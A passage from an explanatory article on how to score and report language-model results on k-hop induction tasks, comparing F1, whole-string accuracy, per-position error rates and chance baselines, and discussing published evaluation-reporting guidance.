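"F1" also needs a definition. In the worked example, F1 is 79.3% if a correct letter counts as the positive result and 90.8% if ⊥ does. Both differ from SQuAD's F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and reference answers.

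Whole-string accuracy is the strictest of these scores, but it counts a string with one mistake the same as a string with 31. It also falls as strings get longer. A model with an independent 1% chance of error at each position would get only 37% of 99-letter strings fully right. The worked example reaches 30% despite an all-position error of 15.1% because its mistakes are concentrated in 70 strings. If the mistakes were independent, the model would get about one string in ten million fully right.

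Even whole-string scores can need a chance level. Altabaa and colleagues report uncorrected whole-string scores on a task in which the model must list, after each bracket in a string, which symbols may legally come next. In the version with one type of bracket and no limit on nesting, a single fixed sequence of answers is right about 25% of the time. Models that failed on strings of at least 128 bracket pairs scored between 20% and 33%, which could look like partial success.

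A strict score is most useful when reported with an average one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) grades each answer against several criteria and reports both the average share of criteria met and the share of answers that meet all of them. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual criteria, which corresponds to treating the string as the unit.

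The right summary therefore depends on the claim:

- For lookup ability, the applicable-position error is the most direct measure, with wrong letters and missed answers shown separately. Shortcuts can still lower it, so it needs a baseline.
- For a claim that a model computes the whole task, the evidence should include both $e_A$ and $e_0$. Whole-string accuracy is a good addition, since the definition of the task gives a correct output for every position.
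- For usefulness in running text, the average loss over all tokens matters most, because wrong copies also make predictions worse. Splitting that loss by whether the current token has occurred before shows where induction could help and keeps its failures in the score.

### Where published guidance stops

Recent guidance supports the general principle of stating such choices, though most of it concerns whole questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to document the metric and the method of aggregation, keep full logs and report uncertainty. It also recommends measuring the components of an ability separately, which would favour reporting $e_A$ and $e_0$ rather than their average.

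The document defines a test item as an individual question or problem. A k-hop string contains 99 predictions, so under this definition the item could be either the whole string or a single position. The document's closest example of choosing between missed and false answers is a hiring tool. An employer might prefer recall, to avoid overlooking strong candidates, or precision, to filter out unqualified ones. The advice covers existing tests, but not how to design new ones or interpret results.

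*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has a more specific place to record a scored subset. Its system traces each score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a benchmark, a split and a metric. A k-hop researcher could enter "16 hops, applicable positions" as the split and "error rate, averaged over strings" as the metric. This would stretch the meaning of "split", because the paper's examples, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test, divide a benchmark by question rather than by position within a question.

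Their audit of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks found that when several organizations reported results on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in scored positions may not be the cause, but readers couldn't rule them out from a benchmark name and score alone. Including the scoring rule in the metric's name, as in "error at applicable positions", would let readers see which positions were scored wherever the number appears.
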